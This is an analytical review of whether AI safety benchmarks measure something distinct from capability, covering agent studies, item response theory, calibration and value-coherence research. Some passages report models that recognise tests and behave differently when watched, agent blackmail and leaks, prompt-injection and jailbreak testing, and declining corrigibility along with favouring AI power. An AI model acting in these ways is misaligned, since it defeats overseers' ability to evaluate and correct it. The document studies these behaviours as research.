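One link between safety tests remained after the adjustment. AgentHarm scores correlated at 0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks across 19 models. Resampling whole developers, to allow for similarities between related models, gave a plausible range of 0.17 to 0.97. Knowledge and reasoning are therefore unlikely to explain the whole link, although skill at using tools might still contribute.

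AgentHarm's generous treatment of failed attempts doesn't seem to explain the correlation either. The correlation was still 0.67 when the share of harmful tasks each model refused replaced the official score. Missing data are a bigger concern, because two models had no valid AgentHarm result. The correlation would be between 0.46 and 0.78 whatever those models scored, but under some assumptions its margin of error would include zero.

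Both tests measure whether a model will help with something harmful, so their scores should correlate highly if the tests work. The high correlation suggests that they share something beyond general capability, but what they share is willingness to comply with harmful requests, which is much narrower than safety. The adjusted correlation between AgentHarm scores and avoiding blackmail and leaks was only 0.13.

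### Differences between developers

Correlations across a whole panel of models mix differences between developers with differences among each developer's own models. Wang and colleagues separated the two for six developers with at least four models each. For each developer, the table shows the correlation between capability and each safety outcome across its models.

| Developer | Models | Resisting jailbreaks | Avoiding blackmail and leaks |
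|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Anthropic | 5 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Qwen | 5 | 0.80 | −0.90 |
| Google | 4 | −0.40 | −0.60 |
| Meta | 4 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Mistral | 4 | −0.40 | −1.00 |
| Weighted average | | 0.26 | −0.14 |

With so few models per developer, the correlation for any one developer is unreliable. Two unrelated rankings of four models are exact opposites one time in 24, so even Mistral's perfect negative correlation could be chance. But the average correlations are near zero. Capability rose steadily with compute within the model families that Ruan and colleagues studied, and these results show no similar trend for safety.

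By contrast, the differences between developers were large. After capability was adjusted for, the developer accounted for roughly a third of the variation in avoiding blackmail and leaks, and more than half of the variation in resisting jailbreaks. o3-mini, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek-V3 have nearly the same capability but scored 0.99, 0.70 and 0.19 on avoiding blackmail and leaks.

Other benchmarks give similar examples. *ActBench* (2026) tests agents on matched harmless and malicious tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about the same on the harmless tasks (0.94 and 0.92), but their safety scores on the malicious ones were 0.72 and 0.05. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) scores capability and avoidance of harm separately. Claude Opus 4.8 beat Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 0.71 points on capability but did slightly worse on avoiding harm.

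These results fit the idea that safety depends heavily on choices a developer makes in training, such as how much effort to put into teaching refusal. They don't prove it, because developers also differ in their training data and in skills that MMLU and GPQA don't measure.

### Item response theory

The studies so far reduce each benchmark to one score per model, usually a percentage. A percentage counts a question that almost every model passes the same as one that only a few pass. Item response theory, which testing companies use for exams such as the GRE, instead analyses the answers to individual questions, or items.

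The most common version describes each item with two numbers. Difficulty, b, is the level of the underlying trait at which a model has an even chance of passing. Discrimination, a, is how sharply the chance of passing changes around that level. If θ is a model's level of the trait, the formula is:

chance of passing = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

On an item with a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 2, a model at −1 on the trait passes 12% of the time and a model at 1 passes 88% of the time. On an item with the same difficulty but a discrimination of 0.5, the same models pass 38% and 62% of the time. The first item is therefore much better for telling which model has more of the trait.

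A program estimates a, b and θ by searching for the values that make the observed passes and failures most probable. Psychologists call θ "ability", but on a safety test it may have little to do with skill. On a benchmark of harmful requests, for example, a high θ means that the model refuses often.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to answers from 192 models on eight safety benchmarks with more than 5,000 items. That is a large panel for this field but a small one for item response theory, which psychologists often apply to thousands of people. With few models, the estimates can become unstable. For instance, if an item splits the models perfectly, its estimated discrimination grows without limit. The analysis therefore includes assumptions that pull extreme estimates towards ordinary values.

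They then estimated each model's θ separately for each benchmark. They ran a factor analysis on these estimates for the 134 models with a valid score for every item.

### Three dimensions of safety, or three ways of scoring?

One factor explained 47% of the variance in the eight sets of scores, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues chose three factors and named them refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

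| Dimension | Benchmark | What it rewards | How it scores answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | Language model |
| Refusal strictness | SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | Language model |
| Refusal strictness | AHB | Refusing harmful requests in unusual styles | Language model |
| Refusal strictness (reversed) | OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests that look harmful | Language model |
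| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | Text-similarity model |
| Truthfulness | Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | Matching phrases |
| Contextual harm | Health-ORSC | Handling sensitive health requests | Matching phrases |

HarmBench and SORRY-Bench ranked the models very similarly, with a correlation of 0.89. Both correlated negatively with OR-Bench-Hard (−0.67 to −0.77), so models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones (over-refusal).

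Averaging these three scores would mix two opposite tendencies. The average correlation among the three tests is −0.18. Reversing OR-Bench-Hard, so that a high score means more refusals, raises the average correlation to 0.78. The three tests then consistently measure strictness, but a stricter model isn't always safer or better.

Refusal strictness had almost no correlation with truthfulness (0.01) but correlated fairly strongly with contextual harm (0.65). There is good evidence for at least two dimensions, since a separate analysis of all the individual items also rejected a single dimension. A third dimension is less certain, because one version of parallel analysis supported three factors and another supported two.

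The names of the dimensions are also debatable. AdvBench and Do-Not-Answer both reward refusing harmful requests, yet neither falls under refusal strictness. The groups match the tests' scoring methods more closely than their subjects. All four tests in the first group use a language model as the judge, and the two under contextual harm are the only ones scored by checking for set phrases. Some of the structure could therefore come from the scoring.

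*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence that scoring methods matter this much. It compared 53 models on a much larger set of benchmarks. For tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared answer format better predicted how strongly two benchmarks correlated than a shared subject did.

Even a single benchmark can combine several properties. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, used item response theory to study 81 models on HarmBench. Three dimensions predicted the models' answers better than one. They corresponded to direct harmful requests, requests within a longer context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. The copyright items stood out most, probably because they depend on what a model has memorised. Even without them, separating the other two types improved predictions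 slightly.

Stewart and colleagues chose HarmBench because it was the only refusal test, of the four in a widely used safety suite, that still separated the models well. Average pass rates on the other three were between 92% and 94%.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues included no capability benchmark, so their study can show that safety scores don't reduce to one dimension, but not that any of their three dimensions is independent of capability. The truthfulness dimension might follow capability closely, as TruthfulQA did in the 2024 survey. Researchers could check this fairly easily by comparing the published scores with capability results for the same models.

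### Does one factor dominate safety scores?

The strongest recent evidence for a dominant factor is *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026), which tested 24 models in 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, including sycophancy, protecting privacy and accepting correction. About 95% of the correlations between behaviours were positive, with an average of 0.54. The first principal component explained 60% of the variance, and parallel analysis supported only one dimension.

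Across 19 of the models, this general factor had a correlation of 0.72 with Epoch AI's capabilities index, so the two share about 52% of their variance. With 19 models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.9.

This result conflicts with the agent studies, perhaps partly because of the scoring. Claude Opus 4.5 graded every conversation on the same scale and gave top marks to replies that were both appropriate and helpful. A model that refused everything would lose marks, so the trade-off between refusal and over-refusal could largely disappear. A capable model that wrote clearer and more useful replies might also score better on every behaviour. Overall, the grades agreed well with human grades (a correlation of 0.84), but people could favour well-written replies too.

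The choice of models may also affect the result. Anthropic and OpenAI models took the top five places, and Mistral models took the bottom three. If some developers invest more in both capability and safety, the two scores will rise together even if neither affects the other. Petrova and Burden acknowledge that the factor could reflect developers training many behaviours at once.

The larger comparison by Desai and colleagues supports parts of both views. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with one another, much as in the 2024 survey. But the correlation with capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour, so more capable models did worse on those tests. Safety tests with the same stated subject often agreed only weakly, and scores on refusal and over-refusal tests again moved in opposite directions. The main patterns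 held for models from before and after October 2024, so they don't seem specific to one generation of models.

One factor therefore dominates safety scores only in some collections of tests. A single component explained 60% of the variance when one judge graded one set of conversations. Across the eight separately designed benchmarks in the item response study, one factor explained less than half of the variance. In the agent study by Wang and colleagues, a rank-based parallel analysis found no component stronger than expected by chance, though 18 models are too few to rule out such a component.

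Capability still correlates strongly with many safety scores, but the correlation is positive on some benchmarks and negative on others. Knowing only that a benchmark is supposed to measure safety isn't enough to predict whether more capable models will do better or worse on it.

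## Does a correlation with capability mean that a test fails to measure safety?

A correlation with capability does not by itself show that a test fails to measure safety. A safety score can follow capability because the test rewards capability directly, because more capable models really are safer in some respect, or because developers improved both over the same years. The correlation across a panel of finished models looks the same in all three cases.

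A thought experiment helps to separate the possible explanations for the correlation. Suppose a developer could make a model more capable without changing anything else about it. If its score on a safety benchmark rises but it behaves no more safely in use, the benchmark partly measures capability. If the model does become safer, capability is a cause of the safety property. If neither the score nor the behaviour changes, the correlation in the panel comes from a confounder, such as a growing budget that pays for both more compute and more safety training.

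More than one of these can be true of the same benchmark, and capability can also lower a safety score.

### When the right answer takes knowledge or reasoning

In one question from the bias test BBQ, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. Desai and colleagues point out that a model might choose John because it is biased or because it reasons badly. The question therefore partly measures capability. Across their panel, BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests, by 0.15 on average. Some of that gap may come from BBQ questions whose answers are in the text, since ambiguous questions like the gym one correlated only weakly with capability in the 2024 survey. BBQ accuracy is still often the only bias result that developers publish with a new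 commercial model.

The same check gave the opposite result for OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal. Its correlations with other over-refusal tests were 0.52 to 0.62 higher than its correlations with tests of reasoning, knowledge or comprehension.

Knowledge can also make a model look worse. DecodingTrust-Fair, another bias test, asks a model to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, based on details such as age, education, race and gender. Models lose marks if they predict high incomes more often for some groups than for others. A model that knows how incomes differ between groups may reproduce the gap in its predictions, which could explain why models with better scores on knowledge tests tended to do worse on this test.

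Calibration is a rare case where we can write down exactly how capability gets into the score. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the model's confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. Ren and colleagues split it into two parts:

Brier score = average of (p − c)² + average of p(1 − p)

Here c is the model's confidence and p is the share of answers it gets right at that confidence. The first part measures calibration. The second depends only on accuracy and shrinks as accuracy approaches 100%. The table applies the formula to two invented models that each state the same confidence every time.

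| Model | Confidence | Share correct | Calibration part | Accuracy part | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| B | 100% | 95% | 0.0025 | 0.0475 | 0.05 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated and model B is overconfident, but B has a much better Brier score. Ren and colleagues found the same problem in real chat models. On MMLU questions, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while a measure based on the calibration part of the score alone had a correlation of only 0.20.

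The Brier score is still a reasonable way to compare calibration methods on a single model, because accuracy stays roughly constant, but it misleads when used to compare different models. Wang and colleagues take a similar view of agent benchmarks, following a principle from educational testing that validity is a property of a particular use of a score, not of the test itself.

Whether a correlation with capability is a problem depends on the property being measured as well as on how the test is used. A measure of bias should not reflect reading skill. But medical knowledge is part of giving patients correct medical information, so a test of that property would be worse if it ignored medical knowledge.

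### When harm takes skill

As the agent studies showed, AgentHarm gives the same credit for a failed attempt at a harmful task as for a refusal. A model can therefore look safe because it isn't good enough at using tools.

Skill distorts a safety score that is supposed to show whether a model is willing to do harm. But it is a legitimate part of a score that is supposed to show how much damage the model could do today, because a model that can't carry out a cyberattack is less dangerous than one that can, whatever its inclinations. This kind of safety doesn't last, since a willing model's attempts will start to succeed if the developer makes it more capable and does nothing about its willingness.

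Incompetence can also affect a score when a model gives answers that the grader can't read. On InjecAgent, the prompt injection test, the share of valid outputs ranged from 39% to 100% across the models in Wang and colleagues' panel. A model whose garbled output contains no harmful action could seem very resistant to attack. Wang and colleagues scored only the valid outputs, then checked what would happen if all the invalid ones counted as safe, or all as successful attacks.

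Ren and colleagues note that greater capability can make a model more truthful and less prone to accidents, but also more useful to someone who wants to build a weapon. They conclude that AI doesn't necessarily become safer as it becomes more capable.

### When safety training arrived in the same years

Newer models are often both more capable and better trained for safety. For this reason, shash42, a reader commenting on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, called the capabilities correlation "more a metric of how AI progress has been in the past" than a fact about the benchmark. The reader's example was the removal of dangerous knowledge, which WMDP counts as unsafe. More capable models currently do worse on WMDP, but if developers began to remove such knowledge from their newest models, the correlation could become positive without any change to the test.

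The conference version of the 2024 survey by Ren and colleagues contains a real example of such a shift. It reports results for six types of harmful request from HarmBench, without any jailbreak. Across the six types, the correlation between capability and safe responses ranged from −0.54 to −0.41 among base models and from −0.37 to 0.24 among chat models. Both groups received the same requests, so the likely cause of the difference is the chat models' further training.

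In this case safety training raises the score, and capability is neither a cause of safety nor part of the measurement. The confounder is whatever leads developers to increase both, such as time or money. Wang and colleagues found large differences between developers with equally capable models, which also suggests that safety and capability don't have to rise together.

Safety training may work better on a more capable model, because a model that understands a disguised request is more likely to apply what it learned about refusing. Capability would then be a partial cause of safety, but only in models that had received such training. A researcher could test this by giving small and large models the same safety training and comparing how much each one improved.

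### When models recognise the test

A model with evaluation awareness, the ability to tell when someone is testing it, could behave better during the test than in ordinary use. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release for an international review of AI risks, some models can now distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly.

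The best models are fairly good at recognising tests. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a study that scored this ability from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect accuracy). Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.95 on records of agents at work, compared with 0.996 for people. On ordinary chats, the best models scored between 0.71 and 0.77, compared with 0.81 for people.

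It is less clear whether this ability grows steadily with model size. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that it does, based on 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to tell test prompts from ordinary ones, and the probes worked better on larger models. But the main analysis left out the Qwen models, which didn't follow the trend. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) found no uniform rise across 11 models, and in two families the signal was sometimes weaker in larger models.

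Training seems to matter more than size, at least among smaller open models. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues tested 37 of them in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), using the same scale from 0.5 to 1. A tenfold increase in parameters added about 0.07 to the score, while training a model to follow instructions added between 0.05 and 0.17. Many of the models seemed to recognise a benchmark's format more than its purpose. On prompts that separated the two, the best score fell from 0.71 to 0.62. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) likewise found that models with fewer than 14 billion parameters rely mainly on format, though the largest of them had begun to shift away from it.

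Nayan and colleagues also measured whether such cues affect behaviour. They gave 35 models harmful requests from HarmBench with different introductions. The models complied with 18% of the plain requests on average. Telling the models that a grader would assess the answer reduced compliance to 13%, and telling them that the situation was real reduced it to 12%. Describing the situation as hypothetical raised compliance by 30 percentage points in one model.

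Nayan and colleagues conclude that benchmark scores are an upper limit on how safely a model will behave in use. Their results don't quite show this, because the models were most careful when told that the situation was real. The results do show that a few words of context can change the same model's safety score by five points or more.

If a capable model gets a better score because it has recognised the test, capability is part of what the test measures. This effect is harder to detect than the problem with BBQ. Anyone who reads the question about Maria and John can see that answering it requires reasoning, but a refusal from a model that has recognised a test looks the same as any other refusal.

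### The bitter lesson argument

Ren and colleagues write in their preprint that a benchmark highly correlated with capabilities "likely measures capabilities rather than distinct safety attributes". For comparison, they cite a correlation of 0.82 between the mathematics scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college admission tests designed to measure similar skills. Several safety benchmarks correlated about as strongly with the capabilities score. Ren and colleagues call two of them, GPQA and QuALITY, redundant because they offer little information beyond what capability tests provide.

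Their argument, based on Sutton's "Bitter Lesson", is that researchers should work on the safety properties that don't currently improve with capability. This depends on a forecast that the properties which now improve with capability will keep doing so as models grow.

*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* adds a reason for urgency. If AI systems take over much of AI research and progress speeds up sharply, safety work may get only a small share of the available computing power. The paper warns against wasting that share on goals that amount to making models more intelligent.

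The argument about priorities is stronger than the claim of redundancy. Even if two tests rank today's models almost identically, they can give different results for a model trained differently. TruthfulQA scores closely followed capability in the survey, but if a developer trained a very capable model to repeat popular misconceptions, TruthfulQA would probably detect the change, while a mathematics test would not.

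A measure that correlates with capability can also reflect progress unrelated to capability. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), by Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika, who also worked on the survey, gives the example of anomaly detection, or noticing unusual inputs. More accurate models tend to be better at it, but some methods improve it without simply raising accuracy.

Ren and colleagues accept part of this. Their conference paper says that researchers should keep measuring properties that improve with scale, especially dangerous capabilities. The forum post also distinguishes diagnostic benchmarks, which check whether a model has reached some threshold, from benchmarks on which researchers try to raise scores, and applies the argument only to the second kind.

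### Objections to the argument

The objection about past progress damages the forecast most, because the forecast needs the correlation to continue. The user adamk, who co-wrote the survey, replied to shash42, "We don't claim that correlations observed for one set of models will persist". Adamk's defence that correlations are only a starting point is reasonable, but it weakens the forecast. If the correlation exists because developers added more safety training each year, the property will keep improving only while they continue to do so. Researchers who leave the problem because it seems to be improving without their help could therefore help to stop the progress.

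A property can also matter a great deal for safety and still improve with capability. For example, an agent might delete the wrong files because it misunderstood an instruction. A more capable model makes this mistake less often, so the user's files are safer. A benchmark of such accidents would correlate strongly with capability because greater capability helps prevent them. That correlation would not make the benchmark invalid, although safety researchers might still have more useful problems to work on.

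Desai and colleagues also warn against reading too much into correlations. The Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborns, combines five signs that don't have to correlate with each other. Safety may be a similar mixture, so weak correlations between safety tests don't prove that the tests are bad. Their own analysis doesn't remove the general factor that may affect scores on nearly all the benchmarks, so a strong correlation between two benchmarks could come from that factor, whatever they are supposed to measure.

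Finally, we can't judge from a correlation whether the safest model is safe enough. Suppose five models, from least to most capable, resist 50%, 51%, 52%, 53% and 54% of jailbreaks. The rank correlation with capability is 1, but nearly half the attacks on the best model work. If each new model gained one more point, it would take another 45 models to reach 99%. Even 99% might not be enough against a persistent attacker. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, 100 attempts would give the attacker a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

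Another commenter on the forum post, nostalgebraist, raised a version of this problem and suggested that people can use a metric for safetywashing only if it "increases a lot when you increase capabilities", which depends on slope rather than correlation. The author, adamk, largely agreed, replying that if scores barely differ between weak and strong models, a method aimed specifically at safety will usually stand out even when the correlation is high. But adamk added that scores can also vary little for reasons unrelated to a benchmark's quality.

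Measuring the slope would show how fast a score improves, but someone still has to decide what score is good enough. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) argues that current benchmarks give little help with that decision, because they lack standard metrics and don't make clear what a score implies about real-world safety.

### Why a high correlation can be both a fault and a goal

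The survey's conference version recommends benchmarks with low capabilities correlations, but it also recommends training methods that raise those correlations. It calls a strong correlation "a good outcome" if the safety metric is meaningful.

Both recommendations can be right, because the first concerns measurement and the second concerns outcomes. Suppose a small, a medium and a large model each resist 50% of jailbreaks, and the test measures resistance accurately. A new training method then teaches models to reason about the purpose of a request. Larger models reason better, so the three now resist 60%, 75% and 90%. The scores now correlate with capability, which they didn't before, but the test is as accurate as it was. The models are safer, and the next large model will probably be safer still if its developer uses the same method.

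A bias test that consists mainly of difficult reading questions might also have a correlation of 1 with capability across the three models, but only because the larger ones read better. The correlation would then come from a flaw in the test, whereas in the jailbreak example it comes from successful training. A researcher can't distinguish these cases from the correlation alone and needs to know why the scores rise.

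In an example from Ren and colleagues, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers, made larger models less toxic. This had been hard to achieve with basic training on text and simple instruction training. If toxicity scores now correlate more closely with capability as a result, that doesn't make toxicity benchmarks worse measures.

The two recommendations conflict if developers apply the first one mechanically. If a successful training method raised a benchmark's correlation with capability, developers following the preprint's advice to avoid highly correlated benchmarks would drop it, even though they still needed it to check that the method worked on newer models. The conference version says that further work on a benchmark is "unnecessary" once its correlation is high enough, because general progress will solve it automatically.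 But the same paper also concedes that a high correlation may not be enough to achieve the property fully. A better rule would be to use the correlation to decide where to spend research time, and to keep running the test whatever the correlation is.

The second recommendation also depends on having a sound test. A training method could raise the correlation by making small models less safe, or by teaching only the more capable models to recognise the benchmark. Either would count as progress by the survey's measure.

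## How much does a correct directional prediction about model safety prove?

A correct directional prediction proves very little if general capability would have produced the same result, but it can prove much more if capability pushes the scores the other way. Meehl wanted theories to predict results that would be improbable without the theory. For language models, anyone can use published correlations to estimate how probable a result would be without the theory.

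The illustrative estimates below use the capabilities correlations that Ren and colleagues reported for 26 chat models in their preprint. The survey doesn't include these calculations.

### What capability alone would produce

If capability is the only link between two safety tests, the correlation between them is roughly the product of their capabilities correlations, as in a one-factor model. The capabilities correlations of ETHICS and TruthfulQA are 0.82 and 0.81, so the two tests should correlate at about 0.66 even if moral knowledge and truthfulness have no effect on each other.

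The rule also works for negative correlations. The sycophancy test, on which a higher score means less flattery, has a capabilities correlation of −0.67, so its expected correlation with ETHICS is 0.82 × −0.67, or −0.55. Someone with no evidence could therefore predict the right direction by inventing a theory that moral knowledge causes flattery, perhaps because a model that learns what people value also learns what they like to hear.

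The survey's capability benchmarks provide a rough check on the rule. The rule predicts an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of benchmarks, based on each benchmark's correlation with the capabilities score, and the actual average was 0.675. This is an easy check, because the score is calculated from those same benchmarks. Safety tests may have things in common other than capability, which the rule doesn't account for.

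The chance that a study would "confirm" the flattery theory follows in four steps.

1. Fisher's transformation converts a correlation r into z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which has nearly the same sampling error whatever the size of r. Ignoring the sign, a correlation of 0.55 gives a z of 0.618.
2. The standard error of z is 1/√(n − 3). With 26 models, it is 1/√23, or 0.209.
3. A one-sided test at the 5% level requires a z of at least 1.645 × 0.209, or 0.343. This corresponds to a measured correlation of 0.33.
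4. The expected z is 2.97 standard errors, which is 1.32 more than the test requires. The chance of a significant result is therefore about 91%.

The table shows the same calculation for other pairs of tests. The percentages are approximate, partly because rank correlations have slightly larger sampling errors than the formula assumes.

| Pair of tests | Capabilities correlations | Expected correlation | Chance of "confirming" its direction |
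|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS and TruthfulQA | 0.82 and 0.81 | 0.66 | 98% |
| Sycophancy and WMDP (biology) | −0.67 and −0.88 | 0.59 | 95% |
| ETHICS and sycophancy | 0.82 and −0.67 | −0.55 | 91% |
| AdvGLUE and AlpacaEval | 0.66 and 0.60 | 0.40 | 65% |
| TruthfulQA and Discrim-Eval | 0.81 and 0.33 | 0.27 | 38% |
| Discrim-Eval and CrowS-Pairs | 0.33 and 0.29 | 0.10 | 12% |

Sycophancy and WMDP should correlate positively because more capable models do worse on both. A theory that ignorance of biology makes models less flattering predicts the same correlation, so its prediction would succeed 95% of the time. The two bias tests in the last row barely correlate with capability, so a significant correlation between them would be much harder to dismiss as an effect of capability.

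### From success to evidence

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result supports a theory. It is the probability of the result if the theory is true, divided by its probability if the theory is false. Multiplying the odds that the theory is true before the result by this ratio gives the odds after it.

Suppose a true theory would pass a test 95% of the time and a false theory would pass 5% of the time, by chance. Passing then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.05, or 19, in favor of the true theory. If general capability raises the false theory's pass rate to 91%, the ratio falls to 0.95/0.91, or about 1.04. Even if the true theory were certain to pass, the ratio would be only about 1.10.

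Meehl thought that at most about one in ten theories in the softer areas of psychology was true or close to it. If a theory about models starts with the same 10% chance, a correct prediction with a likelihood ratio of 19 raises that chance to 68%, while one with a ratio of 1.04 raises it to 10.4%.

A failed prediction would be somewhat more informative. A true theory's prediction fails 5% of the time and a false theory's 9%, so the likelihood ratio is 0.56, and the probability that the theory is true falls from 10% to about 6%.

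Repeating the study doesn't help much. It would take 69 successes in a row, each on a separate panel, to match the evidence from one success with a ratio of 19. Researchers don't have 69 separate panels, because most studies test many of the same models. The baseline of 91% is also only an estimate. If the true figure were 95%, the ratio would be 1, and even repeated successes would provide no evidence.

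Meehl found the same problem in published research. In one of his examples, 84% of the published tests of a true theory succeeded, compared with 74% for a false one. The gap may be even smaller, because Meehl gave each of two background assumptions an 85% chance of being right but seems to have included only one in his calculation. Including both lowers the figure for the true theory to 79%.

A researcher could instead predict that moral knowledge and sycophancy are more strongly related than capability can explain. This is a better test, but a panel of 26 models is too small to detect the extra correlation unless it is large. If capability alone produces a correlation of −0.55, sampling error could easily give a measured value anywhere from −0.21 to −0.77.

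### Predictions against the trend

A theory that moral knowledge makes models flatter people less would predict a positive correlation between ETHICS and the sycophancy test, whereas capability alone should produce a correlation of −0.55. Capability and sampling error alone would produce a significant positive correlation about two times in a million.

The likelihood ratio would then be in the hundreds of thousands. That figure is too high to take literally, because mistakes like the apparent sign error in the survey's MACHIAVELLI results are far more common than two in a million. If such errors produced a false success in one study in a hundred, the ratio could not exceed 100. A ratio of 100 would still be strong evidence against capability as the explanation.

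It would be weaker evidence for the theory itself, because capability isn't the only rival explanation. A developer could produce the same positive correlation by training its most capable models especially hard against flattery, even if moral knowledge had no effect.

Predictions about a test that is only weakly correlated with capability fall between these extremes. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily agents choose dangerous actions, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and chatbot ratings based on people's votes. If a second test had a capabilities correlation of 0.82, the expected correlation between the two tests would be 0.08. With 26 models, a false theory that guessed the direction correctly would succeed about 10% of the time. A success would therefore be useful evidence, with a likelihood ratio of about 9.

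### When the models are related

These calculations treat the 26 models as independent, but they come from only eight developers, and related models add less information than independent ones.

Suppose the 26 models carry as much information as ten independent ones. The usual significance test still requires a z of 0.343, because it uses a standard error of 0.209. The real standard error is 1/√7, or 0.378, so z will exceed 0.343 by chance about 18% of the time instead of 5%, even if the two safety tests are unrelated and neither follows capability.

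The figure of ten is realistic only if each developer's models are similar enough. Under a standard formula for grouped samples, the panel would be equivalent to about ten independent models if differences between developers accounted for two-thirds of the variation in both scores. If they accounted for half, it would be equivalent to about 14, and the false-positive rate would be 13%.

The problem is probably smaller for knowledge tests, because scores vary widely within a family. The survey's Qwen models, for example, range from 0.5 billion to 110 billion parameters. The problem is probably larger for refusal tests, whose results depend more on a developer's training choices.

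Related models also make it harder to detect real effects. If the sample provides only as much information as ten independent models, the chance of "confirming" the flattery theory falls from 91% to 77%. The likelihood ratio against pure chance falls most, because false successes become more common and true theories fail more often. A prediction against the trend is less affected, because capability and sampling error would still produce a significant positive correlation between ETHICS and the sycophancy test only about 0.5% of the time.

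### Do more capable models have more coherent values?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models which of two outcomes they preferred, using outcomes such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. Models with higher MMLU scores were more decisive and had fewer cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle.

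A utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how much the model values it, also predicted larger models' choices better than smaller models' choices. More capable models came closer to valuing a gamble at the probability-weighted average value of its outcomes. When the models had to infer the probabilities themselves, the distance from that average had a correlation of −0.68 with MMLU scores.

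The claim that coherence on these tests rises with capability is a description that doesn't depend on any theory, so Meehl's objection doesn't apply to it. But Mazeika and colleagues also conclude that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense", and the upward trend is weaker evidence for that conclusion.

A simpler explanation is that more capable models answer questions more reliably. A model that misreads some questions, or tends to choose whichever option comes first, will contradict itself more often, whatever its values. Mazeika and colleagues showed each pair of options in both orders and combined the answers, which makes a model that always picks the first option look indifferent.

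If reliability alone produced a correlation of 0.50 between coherence and MMLU, a panel of 23 models would show a significant trend in the expected direction 79% of the time. Finding that trend would then favour emergent values by a likelihood ratio of at most 1.27.

Reliability could also explain some of the more worrying results. The study measures corrigibility, or how willing a model is to have its preferences changed, by correlating the size of a change with how much the model values the outcome in which it happens. This score fell as models became more capable. But random errors pull correlations towards zero, so if all the models disliked large changes equally, the more reliable ones would still have more negative scores. Models' utilities also became more similar to each other with scale, which would happen if models of all sizes had similar preferences and the larger ones expressed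 them with fewer errors.

Some findings don't fit this explanation. Models moderately favoured outcomes that gave AI systems non-coercive power, and this tendency didn't change with capability. If falling error explained everything, the tendency should have become stronger. The study also found that larger models valued some situations for what they were likely to lead to, but this effect disappeared when the probabilities were unrealistic. Consistent answers alone would not produce that difference, although understanding cause and effect is itself a capability.

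*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) repeated the coherence test with 20 models that had to begin the tasks they chose. When the models chose between pairs of questions to answer, more capable models tended to have fewer preference cycles (a correlation of −0.67). More capable models also tended to have stronger preferences, with correlations of 0.51 for questions and 0.55 for professional tasks.

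The researchers then removed the models that strongly favoured one position on the page. For questions, the rank correlation between capability and cycles weakened from −0.65 to −0.43, with 14 models left. For professional tasks, the ordinary correlation was only −0.25, with 13 models left. Neither correlation was statistically significant after the removal. Smaller panels give less certain results, so this doesn't show that the trend was false.

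Wang, Lobanova and colleagues prefer the full panel because, they argue, choices driven by an option's position are also incoherent. This is a fair defence of the coherence measure, but it doesn't support the argument for emergent values, because a model could lose a bias towards the first option without gaining any values.

In the study, capability also correlated with how often models used tools (0.65) and how many topics they covered (0.56) when they had free time and a set of tools. This makes it easy to invent another theory, that coherent preferences make agents busier. The product rule gives an expected correlation between coherence and tool use of 0.67 × 0.65, or 0.44, so panels of 20 models would "confirm" the theory 61% of the time.

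### A harder test of coherence

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested the same idea with a more demanding prediction. They took 100 of the outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They compared every version with 30 other statements. A coherent model should choose a better version at least as often as a worse one when each is compared with the same statement.

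When models compared two versions directly, they chose the better one 97% of the time on average. Even Ministral 3B, one of the smallest models, did so 91% of the time. But across 16 model configurations, only 59.5% of the seven-step sequences had no reversals, and more capable models weren't consistently better. With reasoning on, GPT-5.4 Mini scored 74%, compared with 59% for the larger GPT-5.4. Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, scored 60% without reasoning.

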